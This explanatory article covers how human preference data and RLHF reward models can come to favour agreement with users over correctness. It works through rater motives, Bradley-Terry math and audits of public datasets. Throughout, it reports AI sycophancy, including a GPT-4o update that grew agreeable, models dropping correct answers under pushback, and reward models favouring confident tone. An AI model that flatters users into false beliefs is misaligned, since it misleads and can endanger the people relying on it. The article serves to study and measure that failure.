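# Separating user approval from correctness in human preference data

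## How preference data is made and where approval enters it

Preference data is a collection of judgements, mostly by people, about which of two answers from a language model is better. Companies that build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use it late in training. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing (pre-training), then to imitate example answers to instructions (supervised fine-tuning). Developers then use preference data to adjust the model toward answers that people prefer, because much of what people want from an assistant is easier to recognise than to write down as a rule.

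A person may prefer an answer because it is correct or because it agrees with what the user already thought. The data includes only the choice, not the reason for it. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model agreeing with a user when it should have corrected, qualified or resisted what the user said.

Concern about approval-seeking models predates most measurements of the behaviour. In *Why AI Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning*, Cotra (2021) described "Sycophant" models that single-mindedly pursue human approval, and warned that fallible evaluators would sometimes approve of bad behaviour because it looked good. According to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), Perez and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions from users who had introduced themselves as holding some view, and found that the answers followed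 that view (*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, 2022).

### From a prompt to a score

Suppose a user writes, "Lightning never strikes the same place twice, so the oak it hit last summer must be the safest spot in my garden, right?" This belief is common but false, since lightning hits tall objects repeatedly. The belief is the user's stance, meaning the belief, preference or self-assessment that a message states or implies. A model produces two responses, one that confirms the belief and compliments the user on thinking ahead, and another that corrects it and adds that nobody should shelter under a tree in a storm.

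A rater reads both responses and labels one as better. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up one comparison. This one is a mixed pair, because one response agrees with the user's stance and the other corrects it.

Studies differ in how they collect and weight preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked each rater to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, so one ranking yields up to 36 comparisons. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let raters mark how strong each preference was, then discarded the weakest and weighted the rest equally. A rater's firm conviction that the lightning answer could get someone killed therefore counts exactly as much as a moderate liking for its tone.

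The comparisons then train a reward model, which is a language model that returns a single number for a prompt and a response. To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_a \text{ preferred to } y_b \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_a)-r(x,y_b)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_a)-r(x,y_b))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_a$ and $y_b$ are the responses, $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so a single score means nothing on its own. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would not change any prediction.

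For a comparison in which the rater preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is large when the reward model assigned a low probability to the response the rater chose. Training raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's, with larger changes when the model assigned the choice a lower probability. If the correcting response leads by one point, another vote for it widens the lead slightly, while a vote for the agreeing response narrows it by about 2.7 times as much. If 60 raters in 100 prefer the correction and 40 prefer the agreement, these changes balance at a lead of about 0.41 points.

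This procedure is the same whatever reasons the 40 had for their votes. Bai and colleagues checked how well score differences predicted their raters' choices, and found a very good match for reward models trained only on helpfulness data. But a reward model that predicts raters' choices perfectly still gives the wrong answer the higher score on a question that most raters get wrong.

### From a score to a trained model

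The simplest use of the scores is best-of-N, in which the developer generates N responses to the same prompt, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the model. Bai and colleagues used this method, usually with N = 16, to produce responses for a later round of labelling, so the early labels influenced which responses later raters saw.

Reinforcement learning does change the model. The model under training (the policy, in the field's vocabulary) writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this process can drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) write it in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises, on each prompt,

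$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of responses lies from that of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. A larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty and allows more optimization of the score, much as a larger N does in best-of-N. The whole procedure, from labels to trained policy, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the scores favour agreement with the user on some prompts, either method can produce responses that agree more often on those prompts.

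A model can already be sycophantic before preference training, though. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three open models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, at every major training checkpoint. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after the preference stage. That stage raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the one benchmark with an answer key, which counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, the score fell for two of the three models.

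This result may not carry over to the large commercial assistants. The models are small, and in the preference stages their developers trained the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The other two benchmarks count gentleness in personal advice and agreement with opinions, some of which may be appropriate. Still, the result is a good reason not to blame raters for every sycophantic answer.

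### Who labels, and what they can know

Some developers pay workers to play the user. Bai and colleagues hired crowdworkers, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to hold open-ended conversations with a model and choose the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. The resulting public dataset, HH-RLHF, appears repeatedly in later research. A worker who types the lightning question knows what they meant by it and can tell whether a response addressed it, but they may have invented the need behind it and have no plan to stand under an oak. The researchers chose their regular workers for the quality of their writing, expecting good writers to also be good judges, and did not filter them on the quality of their labels. In a later check, the workers and the researchers agreed about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

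Real users can also vote on answers to their own questions. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example, a public website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and choose one of four options: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so that a model's reputation can't influence it. These users know better than any hired rater why they asked the question and what they already understood. But people mostly ask about things they don't know, and a user with a misconception is poorly placed to notice it.

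Consumer products gather less detailed user feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that an update to GPT-4o had added a reward signal based on these clicks in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. The company wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". It believed that the new signal and other changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because the update combined several changes, the episode does not isolate the effect of the clicks.

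A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also rates one answer rather than comparing two, and ratings of single answers drift over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tracked Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Choices between two answers seem to keep their meaning better over time, which is one argument for using them as preference data.

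The remaining common choice of rater is a third party. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who worked mostly on prompts submitted by OpenAI's customers. The contractors had to infer what each prompt's author wanted from the text alone, and they skipped prompts where the task was very unclear. Such a rater may misread the user, as the researchers acknowledged, but gains nothing from a reassuring answer.

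Even with an independent rater, someone must still decide what the rater should reward. When criteria clashed during training, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first. In their final evaluations, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The same person might well label the same two answers differently under the two instructions.

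Developers also use another language model (an LLM judge) to label answers, or score them against ground truth, a standard set independently of any rater, such as a reference key or a unit test. Ground truth removes the influence of the rater's taste, but only for the part of an answer that the key or test covers.

### Four routes for a wrong answer

A rater who shares the user's mistake, such as the belief that lightning never strikes twice, will prefer the response that agrees with it and think they are rewarding accuracy. Shapira and colleagues call this self-agreement. They conjecture that raters who wrote the prompt themselves produce more sycophantic reward models than independent raters do, since the author of a mistaken message is likely to hold the mistaken belief. That seems plausible for unusual errors, but independent raters probably help less with popular misconceptions, because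 they may well hold them too.

A rater can also know that the oak is dangerous and still choose the friendlier answer because they want the user to feel supported. Shapira and colleagues list this as a separate cause, where the preferred response looks more supportive or saves the user's face. When the rater is the user, they prefer the response because they enjoy being supported. This is a real preference rather than a factual mistake, so giving the rater more facts would not remove it.

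Other raters cannot check whether a response is correct. Bai and colleagues told their workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work, even though broken links are among the easiest falsehoods to catch. Being unable to check does not by itself make raters favour responses that agree with the user. If half the raters know the answer and the other half guess at random, the correct response still wins 75% of the votes. The guessing shrinks its lead in the scores, and any habit the guessing raters share, such as trusting the user's premise, can shrink that lead further or reverse it.

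Confident writing is one thing that sways people who cannot check the facts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists authoritative tone and formatting among the surface features that win human approval and that a reward model then learns to favor. Bai and colleagues wrote two responses by hand to a question about how American presidential elections work. One admits ignorance and suggests a web search. The other is a fluent explanation that puts the number of electors at 270 (there are 538; 270 is the number needed to win). Their reward models strongly preferred the fluent one. The researchers suggest that the models may have scored the responses wrongly because the text was unlike the model-written samples used in training. The user expresses no opinion in this example, so agreement with the user cannot explain the preference. In a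 mixed pair, polish can help either response, and the danger is greatest when the agreeing response is assured and the correcting one hedges.

All four raters record the same label in the dataset, but the remedies differ. Better-informed raters would address a shared mistake, different instructions would address a wish to be supportive, and time and sources would help the rater who cannot check the answer.

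### Why agreement is not itself the fault

Users are often right. If the person with the oak had written that a tree is a bad place to wait out a storm, the best response would agree, and a rater would be right to prefer it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) bases its measurements on the distinction between this warranted agreement and the unwarranted kind. Before counting an agreeing response as a failure, its grading method classifies the user's claim as valid, partly valid, refuted, unsupported, contested among experts, a matter of faith or values, or a personal experience that no outsider can verify. A user who writes that thunder frightens them, for example, has made no error to correct. The method also counts strongly challenging a valid claim as a fault, so a model cannot score well by arguing with everyone.

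Counting how often the more agreeable response wins therefore mixes good labels with bad ones. In three public datasets, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak overall preference for validating responses, often largest where agreement was appropriate. Good labels can also lead a reward model to favour agreement. If most users in a dataset are right, most of the votes for agreeing responses are deserved, and a reward model can fit those votes either by distinguishing true claims from false ones or by rewarding agreement itself. Rewarding agreement is simpler and would look almost as accurate on that data. The model could then favour the wrong answer about the oak even if no rater ever had.

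## Deciding what "the share due to approval" means

"The share due to approval" in a preference dataset could mean several different quantities, and one can be almost ten times another on the same labels.

A hypothetical dataset has 1,000 mixed pairs, each with one label and from a different user. The user is right in 800 pairs and wrong in 200. When the user is right, the agreeing response is correct and the response that "corrects" the user introduces an error. Raters choose the agreeing response in 85% of the pairs where the user is right and 40% of the pairs where the user is wrong.

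| | Agreeing response wins | Correcting response wins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is right | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| User is wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

The response that agrees with the user wins 760 of the 1,000 pairs, or 76%. The correct response wins 800, or 80%, made up of 680 pairs where the user is right and 120 where the user is wrong. The 680 pairs count toward both totals, so the two percentages can't be separate shares of one whole.

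The 80% is weak evidence that the raters care about correctness. A rater who always picked the agreeing response, without reading either one, would also be correct in 80% of pairs, because 80% of the users are right. The raters in the example caught 120 of the 200 mistaken users, but they also made 120 errors on users who were right.

Eighty labels reward false agreement, which *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) calls sycophantic agreement. They make up 8% of the whole dataset and 40% of the cases where the user is wrong. The 8% is useful for working out how many labels to replace, and the 40% for deciding whether to trust these raters when the user is wrong.

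Most of these figures also depend on the mix of users. If the raters kept the same habits but half the users were wrong, raters would prefer the response that agrees with the user in 62.5% of pairs and the correct response in 72.5%, and false agreement would make up 20% of all labels. Only the 85% and 40% figures would not change. Two datasets can therefore show very different overall percentages even if their raters behave identically, which is one reason estimates from real datasets disagree.

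### Giving agreement and correctness separate weights

The number of labels due to agreement is a causal quantity that depends on how the labels would change if raters stopped caring about agreement. Working it out requires a model of how raters choose. A simple one keeps the Bradley-Terry model and scores each response by adding $a$ points if it agrees with the user and $c$ points if it is correct.

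Where the user is right, the agreeing response has both advantages and leads by $a+c$. Where the user is wrong, it leads by $a-c$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead in score equals the log-odds of winning, meaning the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The two win rates therefore give two equations:

$$a+c=\log\frac{0.85}{0.15}=1.73,\qquad a-c=\log\frac{0.40}{0.60}=-0.41$$

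The solution is $a=0.66$ and $c=1.07$. If two responses were equally correct and only one agreed with the user, the agreeing one would win 66% of the time instead of 50%. If they differed only in correctness, the correct one would win 74% of the time.

If $a$ were zero and $c$ were unchanged, the agreeing response would win 26% of pairs where the user is wrong, instead of 40%, so about 29 of the 80 labels for false agreement would disappear. The other 51 would remain because these raters make mistakes even when they don't favor agreement. Where the user is right, the agreeing response would win 74% of pairs instead of 85%, and about 84 correct labels would become wrong. Overall, the correct response would win 74% of pairs, down from 80%.

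So in this dataset, a preference for agreement makes the labels more accurate overall. It amounts to a crude assumption that the user is right, which is usually true here. But it makes the labels less accurate for users who are wrong, who most need a correction.

Dividing $a$ by $a+c$ attributes 38% of the signal to agreement, but this percentage does not apply to every user. When the user is mistaken, the two weights have opposite effects, and the same division gives −164%.

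### When the data cannot separate the weights

The equations determine $a$ and $c$ separately only because some users in the dataset are wrong. If all 1,000 were right, the labels would determine only the sum $a+c$, which would be 1.73. Raters who cared only about correctness would then produce the same labels as raters who cared only about agreement, and collecting a million more labels would not distinguish them. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

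A handful of mistaken users solves the problem in principle, but is usually too few to estimate $a$ precisely. If we treat the labels as independent, a 95% confidence interval for $a$ runs from about 0.49 to 0.84 with 200 mistaken users, and from about 0.03 to 1.30 with 10 mistaken users in 1,000 and the same win rates. In the second case, the raters might be almost indifferent to agreement, or they might care about it more than correctness.

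Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that two features of a response can't be disentangled if they always occur together, and that disentangling them takes far more data if they nearly always do. They tested the second case on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which each response has separate scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated artificial labels that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following the rest, then trained reward models on versions of the data in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees.

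On new examples with the same correlation as the training data, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% with no correlation to 67.6% with a correlation of 0.9. On examples where a high score on one feature tended to go with a low score on the other, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so a strong correlation is realistic. The experiment did not involve agreement with a user, but agreement and correctness are correlated in much the same way wherever users are mostly right.

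Including mistaken users still does not test the additive model. The model has two unknowns and the data supply two win rates, so it fits perfectly whether or not raters' judgments are additive. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar doubt that the effects of prompts and responses are usually additive. They give the example of conciseness, which people value more in a summary than in creative writing.

Prompts in which the user states no view can test the additive model. When raters choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to such a prompt, neither answer agrees with the user, so only $c$ applies, and the model predicts that the correct answer wins 74% of the time. If it won 85% instead, as it does when the user is right, stating a correct view would have no effect, and stating a wrong one would make raters less accurate. If it won only 60%, as it does when the user is wrong, stating a wrong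 view would do no harm, and stating a correct one would help raters find the answer.

This comparison is fair only if the questions are equally hard in every group, and they probably aren't. People tend to be wrong about hard questions, and raters find the same questions hard. Raters with no preference for agreement would produce exactly the labels in the example if they gave correctness a weight of 1.73 on questions users get right and 0.41 on questions users get wrong. To rule this out, a developer has to present the same question with a correct user stance, a mistaken one and none, so that only the stance changes and the difficulty stays fixed.

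### Whose belief the winning answer matches

Even a well-estimated $a$ does not separate a wish to please the user from self-agreement, in which the rater shares the user's mistake.

Suppose 200 raters each compare two responses to a mistaken user, and 80 vote for the response that falsely agrees with the user. Suppose also that each rater wrote down their own answer before reading the responses, and 80 of them shared the user's mistake. If those 80 raters cast all the votes for false agreement, nobody sided with the user against their own judgement. If they cast 32 of the votes and the other 120 raters cast 48, both groups voted for false agreement 40% of the time, so shared belief explains none of those votes. The preference labels are the same in both cases, so we need the raters' own answers to tell the cases apart.

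Another way to find out is to reverse the user's stance, so that the user denies an answer instead of asserting it. Only a rater who follows the user, rather than their own belief, will switch answers. Shapira and colleagues describe the bias they study as a preference for endorsing whatever the user signals, which can appear with users on both sides of the same issue.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) applied this logic to a small open language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model agreed 90% of the time with a user who thought books were better than movies and disagreed about as often with a user who took the opposite view, which suggests a consistent preference for books rather than sycophancy. On cats and dogs, it usually agreed with whichever side the user took. The method suits matters of taste, where neither answer is correct and there is no $c$ to estimate.

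A rater may also treat the user's statement as evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) argues that a rational agent should do this, so not every shift toward a user's opinion is sycophancy. It tests language models with the same opinion attributed to either the user or an unspecified third party, and measures how much more the models shift when the opinion comes from the user.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) ran a related experiment on four commercial models, using multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. The models adopted false answers from other sources as well as from the user, and far more often from sources that seemed credible. They gave an unsupported claim more weight when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. But telling a model that only a private grader,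 not the user, would see its answer made little difference, which is hard to explain as a simple tendency to please the user.

To judge whether a model should have changed its answer, the same researchers look at the support available at the time, not at whether the new answer was right. By that standard, some of the 80 labels for false agreement could be reasonable errors by raters who couldn't check the answer and knew that most users are right. Human raters may want to please people in ways that models do not, so the findings may not apply to them. The control still applies, because a developer can attribute the claim to somebody else and check whether the votes change.

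Some votes may express no preference at all. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous either-or choices reveal little about this. Suppose many raters see the same comparison and 40% choose the agreeing response. It could be that 40% firmly prefer it and 60% firmly prefer the correction. It could also be that every rater is wavering and would choose agreement four times in ten. Or 80% could have no preference and toss a coin, while the remaining 20% all choose the correction. In that last case, the agreeing response gets 40% of the votes even though nobody prefers it.

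Asking the same raters twice helps show whether they have firm views or waver. Raters with firm views would never contradict themselves, while wavering raters would do so 48% of the time, as often as two different raters disagree. Raters who choose at random are harder to detect this way, because raters in the mixed group would contradict themselves 40% of the time, which is close to the rate for wavering raters. An option to abstain would reveal the ones choosing at random.

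This concern has practical consequences where judgements involve values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Those raters were scoring harm rather than choosing between a correction and an agreeable error, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the problem is here. They are still a reason to doubt any estimated share based on votes the raters might not repeat.

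### From raters' choices to the reward model's scores

For some decisions the raters' motives matter less than the scores that the reward model ends up giving. On a prompt with a false stance, the reward tilt is the mean score of agreeing responses minus the mean score of correcting ones. A positive tilt means that agreement scores higher on average on a prompt where it is wrong. Shapira and colleagues define a quantity that links the raters' choices to this tilt, the mixed-pair bias statistic:

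$$B_{\mathrm{BT}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P_x(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P_x(y_1\succ y_0)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is an agreeing response and $y_0$ a correcting one, each sampled from the starting model, and $P_x(y_1\succ y_0)$ is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing one. The statistic is the average log-odds that a rater prefers an agreeing response to a correcting one on prompt $x$.

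If the agreeing response had a 40% chance of winning in every pair with a mistaken user in the invented dataset, the statistic would be $a-c = -0.41$ on every such prompt. Because this is a net result, a negative value means that correctness outweighs agreement on that prompt, not that raters are indifferent to agreement.

A pooled rate of 40% can also hide large differences between prompts. If agreement won 70% of the time on half the prompts and 10% on the other half, the pooled rate would still be 40%, but the statistic would be +0.85 for the first half and −2.20 for the second. Detecting such differences requires many labels per prompt, and preference datasets often have only one.

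In Shapira and colleagues' Theorem 4, the reward tilt is positive if and only if the mixed-pair bias statistic is positive, provided that some set of scores reproduces the raters' choice probabilities exactly. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any response any score, so training finds scores that match those probabilities. In each mixed pair, the agreeing response's score minus the correcting response's score then equals the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response. Averaging the score differences over all mixed pairs gives the tilt, and averaging the log-odds gives the statistic, so the two are equal. The theorem also holds for alternatives to the logistic function, provided that the same function describes the raters and is used to train the reward model.

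Averaging log-odds can give a different result from counting wins. In the example of the user with the lightning-struck oak, suppose the model has ten equally likely agreeing responses. Nine say mildly that the user is probably right, and 60% of raters prefer each of these to any correction. The tenth urges the user to stand under the oak in the next storm, and only 1% of raters prefer it to a correction.

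Agreement wins nine match-ups in ten and 54% of all the votes. But each mild win contributes only +0.41 to the sum, while the single heavy loss contributes −4.60, so the average is about −0.09. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a small lead and near-unanimous rejection to a very large one. Shapira and colleagues prove that for any average win rate below 100%, there is a case in which agreement wins at least that often and the tilt is still negative.

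A negative tilt is only partly reassuring in this case. The nine mild responses still outscore every correction, so best-of-N selection could easily return one of them. The rare heavy losses are also hard to measure, because it takes hundreds of votes to tell a 1% preference from a 0.1% preference, a difference that shifts that pair's log-odds by 2.3.

Real raters may not fit any set of scores. Theorem 5 allows for this. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average gap, over mixed pairs, between the true choice probability and the one the fitted reward model implies, and suppose all these probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Then

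$$\text{reward tilt}\;\geq\; B_{\mathrm{BT}}(x)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

The tilt must be positive when the statistic exceeds the last term. That term grows quickly as $\delta$ shrinks, because near 0% and 100% a small error in probability produces a large error in score. For example, take a reward model that is off by 3 percentage points on average. If every probability lies between 10% and 90%, a statistic above 0.33 is enough, which is the value when agreement wins 58% of the votes in every pair. If probabilities range from 1% to 99%, the statistic must exceed 3.03, or about 95% of the votes.

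Below the threshold, the statistic and the tilt can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four responses, three of which form a cycle. An agreeing response beats a correction 98% of the time, that correction beats a second correction 94% of the time, and the second correction beats the agreeing response 64% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The statistic is +0.32, mostly because of the 98% win, but the fitted reward model has a tilt of −0.07.

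Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that in such cases Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average win rate against a randomly drawn alternative, provided the data is complete and the scores have no limits. This way of ranking is a voting rule called the Borda count. In the four-response example, the correction that beats the agreeing response has the best average win rate, so it gets the highest score.

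That average depends on which alternatives are in the pool and how often raters see them. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with three responses in which raters attend more closely to some pairs than others, and the fitted reward ranks another response above the one they would judge best on reflection. Anyone who reports the mixed-pair bias statistic should therefore also report how they chose the pairs.

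### Choosing a measure for the decision at hand

The values below all come from the invented dataset.

| Decision | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a new batch of data leans more toward agreement than the last one, given a similar mix of users | How often the agreeing response wins | 76% |
| Whether the labels can stand in for an answer key | How often the correct response wins, compared with always choosing agreement | 80%, against 80% |
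| How many labels to replace | False agreement as a share of all labels | 8% |
| Whether to trust these raters when the user is mistaken | How often agreement wins where the user is wrong | 40% |
| Whether one group of raters has a stronger taste for agreement than another | Agreement weight, from matched questions with correct, mistaken and no stances | 0.66, if the effects add up and the questions are equally hard |
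| Whether to give raters better information or different instructions | False agreement among raters who share the user's mistake, compared with those who don't | Unknown without the raters' own answers |
| Whether a reward model will on average score agreement above correction on a false-stance prompt | Mixed-pair bias statistic for that prompt | −0.41, if all pairs are alike |

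## Auditing an existing preference dataset

Someone who takes over an existing preference dataset usually has the prompts, the responses and the labels, but no answer key and no record of what the raters believed. An audit uses this material to estimate how far the labels favour agreement with the user. Tens of thousands of conversations are too many for people to read, so a language model (the grader) reads most of them.

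A full audit has seven steps:

1. Draw a random sample of comparisons.
2. Keep the ones in which the user states or implies a claim. A user who only asks how tall oaks grow has given the responses nothing to agree with.
3. Label whether the claim is true, without looking at which response won.
4. Grade how far each response agrees with the claim, again without looking at the winner.
5. Compute the win-loss margin. This is the share of pairs in which the preferred response agrees more than the other one, minus the share in which it agrees less.
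6. Compute the margin again for separate slices of the data, above all for true claims and for false ones.
7. Repeat the grading with other graders.

The validity labels from step 3 matter because a positive margin is welcome on true claims but a warning sign on false ones.

### Agreement as one quality among many

Sharma and colleagues ran an early audit without validity labels, testing whether agreement still predicts raters' choices when other qualities of the responses are held equal. They drew 15,000 comparisons at random from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the dataset in which crowdworkers played the user. They used Claude 2 to generate qualities that might matter, then merged similar ones into 23 features (the paper's appendix lists 24), including politeness, humour, structure and truthfulness. GPT-4 then compared the two responses on each feature, labelling which had more of it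 or marking them as about the same.

They then fitted a logistic regression:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if response B does, and 0 if neither does. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much raters reward the feature. This is the additive model from the previous section with 23 weights instead of two. The Bayesian fit starts from the assumption that each weight is probably close to zero, so a feature gets a sizeable weight only if the labels clearly support it.

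On 1,000 comparisons held back for testing, the regression predicted the rater's choice 71.3% of the time. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset, reached about 72%. The named features therefore predicted raters' choices nearly as well as a large network trained on the full text.

Each feature had only a small effect on its own. A response that was ahead on one feature and level on all the others won at most about 56% of the time, instead of 50%. The model's accuracy comes from combining features, since a response ahead on five features of that size would win 77% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also raised a response's chances. When the researchers refitted the model on different parts of the data, or left out one feature at a time, matching the user's beliefs remained one of the strongest predictors,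 although authoritativeness sometimes ranked higher.

The agreement result combines two features. GPT-4 judged which response better matched the user's stated views and, separately, which better matched the user's implied views. These judgments usually coincide, so the identification problem returns in a mild form, and the labels determine the sum of the two weights more precisely than either weight alone. The two estimated weights had a correlation of −0.3, the strongest between any two features, meaning that fits with a larger weight on one tended to have a smaller weight on the other. Sharma and colleagues therefore reported only the combined effect.

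That was a sound choice, and a correlation of −0.3 is mild. But merging favors agreement in the ranking, because its combined effect adds two weights while every other feature has only one. Politeness and friendliness might also have ranked higher if the researchers had merged them.

A more serious limitation is that the regression gives agreement the same weight for every user. It averages over the person who is wrong about the oak and the person who is right, so it can't show whether raters treat them differently.

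### Adding the validity of the claim

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, labelled validity in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries chose among four responses that a model had written to reflect diverse values. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. This left 41,783 examples: 18,060 from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 10,964 from Community Alignment. Each four-way choice yields three pairs, because the chosen response beat three others, so Community Alignment contributed 32,891 pairs.

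Their main grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, gave each claim one of seven validity labels. All the examples below are the researchers' own except the one about eating meat.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Accurate and well supported | The Earth orbits the Sun |
| Partially valid | Contains some truth but lacks an important qualification | Cutting all carbs is the healthiest diet |
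| Invalid | Evidence refutes it | The Great Wall of China is visible from space |
| Unsupported | Testable, but without solid evidence | Turmeric cures arthritis |
| Contested | Evidence on both sides, and experts disagree | Remote work is more productive |
| Religious or value-based | Rests on faith or values rather than evidence | Eating meat is wrong |
| Unverifiable | Concerns the user's own experience | My boss yelled at me today |

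Messages contained an average of 2 to 2.5 claims, and each example received the worst label given to any of its claims. The grader also recorded how open the user seemed to correction, and how much harm wrongly agreeing or wrongly objecting would cause.

It then scored each response from 0 to 6, in this order: strong challenge, soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutral, omission (leaving out a concern the response should have raised), implicit validation and explicit validation. A response that tells the user to stay away from the oak in a storm scores 0. One that helps design a storm shelter under the oak, without comment, scores 5 because it implicitly validates the plan without saying the user is right.

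The last column below leaves out the ties.

| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Equally | Less | Margin | More agreeing response wins, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The margin depends partly on how often the two responses differ in how much they agree with the user. The frequency of ties, where they don't differ, depends on how the responses were generated, not on the raters. With ties excluded, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena show the same preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 59% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 0.36 points. Community Alignment has a small margin because most of its pairs are ties and raters split almost evenly on the rest.

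The researchers also report that the response chosen in Community Alignment was the single most agreeable of the four only 5.3% of the time. This figure means little by itself because, with so many ties, there was often no single most agreeable response to choose. Random choice would produce 25% only if there always were one, so the lower figure isn't enough to show that people rejected agreement.

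Language does not explain the difference between the datasets. HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena are almost entirely English in this sample, and restricting Community Alignment to English lowered its margin only slightly, to +0.7.

### Where the agreeing response wins

The table below gives margins in percentage points, grouped by the validity and content of the user's claims. A dash marks a slice with 100 pairs or fewer.

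| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
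| Unsupported, about the user's own character | – | – | −7.7 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeing response by about 15 points on valid claims but by only 3.4 on invalid moral claims, so most of the agreement they rewarded appears to be deserved. In Chatbot Arena, the margin for invalid moral claims is the largest in the table. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less agreeing response on invalid moral claims.

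Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the setting matters. Someone who describes a quarrel on Chatbot Arena votes on answers to their own message, and may simply pick the one they like. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were playing a role, and Community Alignment's annotators were taking part in a study of values. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in which models wrote the responses and what people asked about, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who votes.

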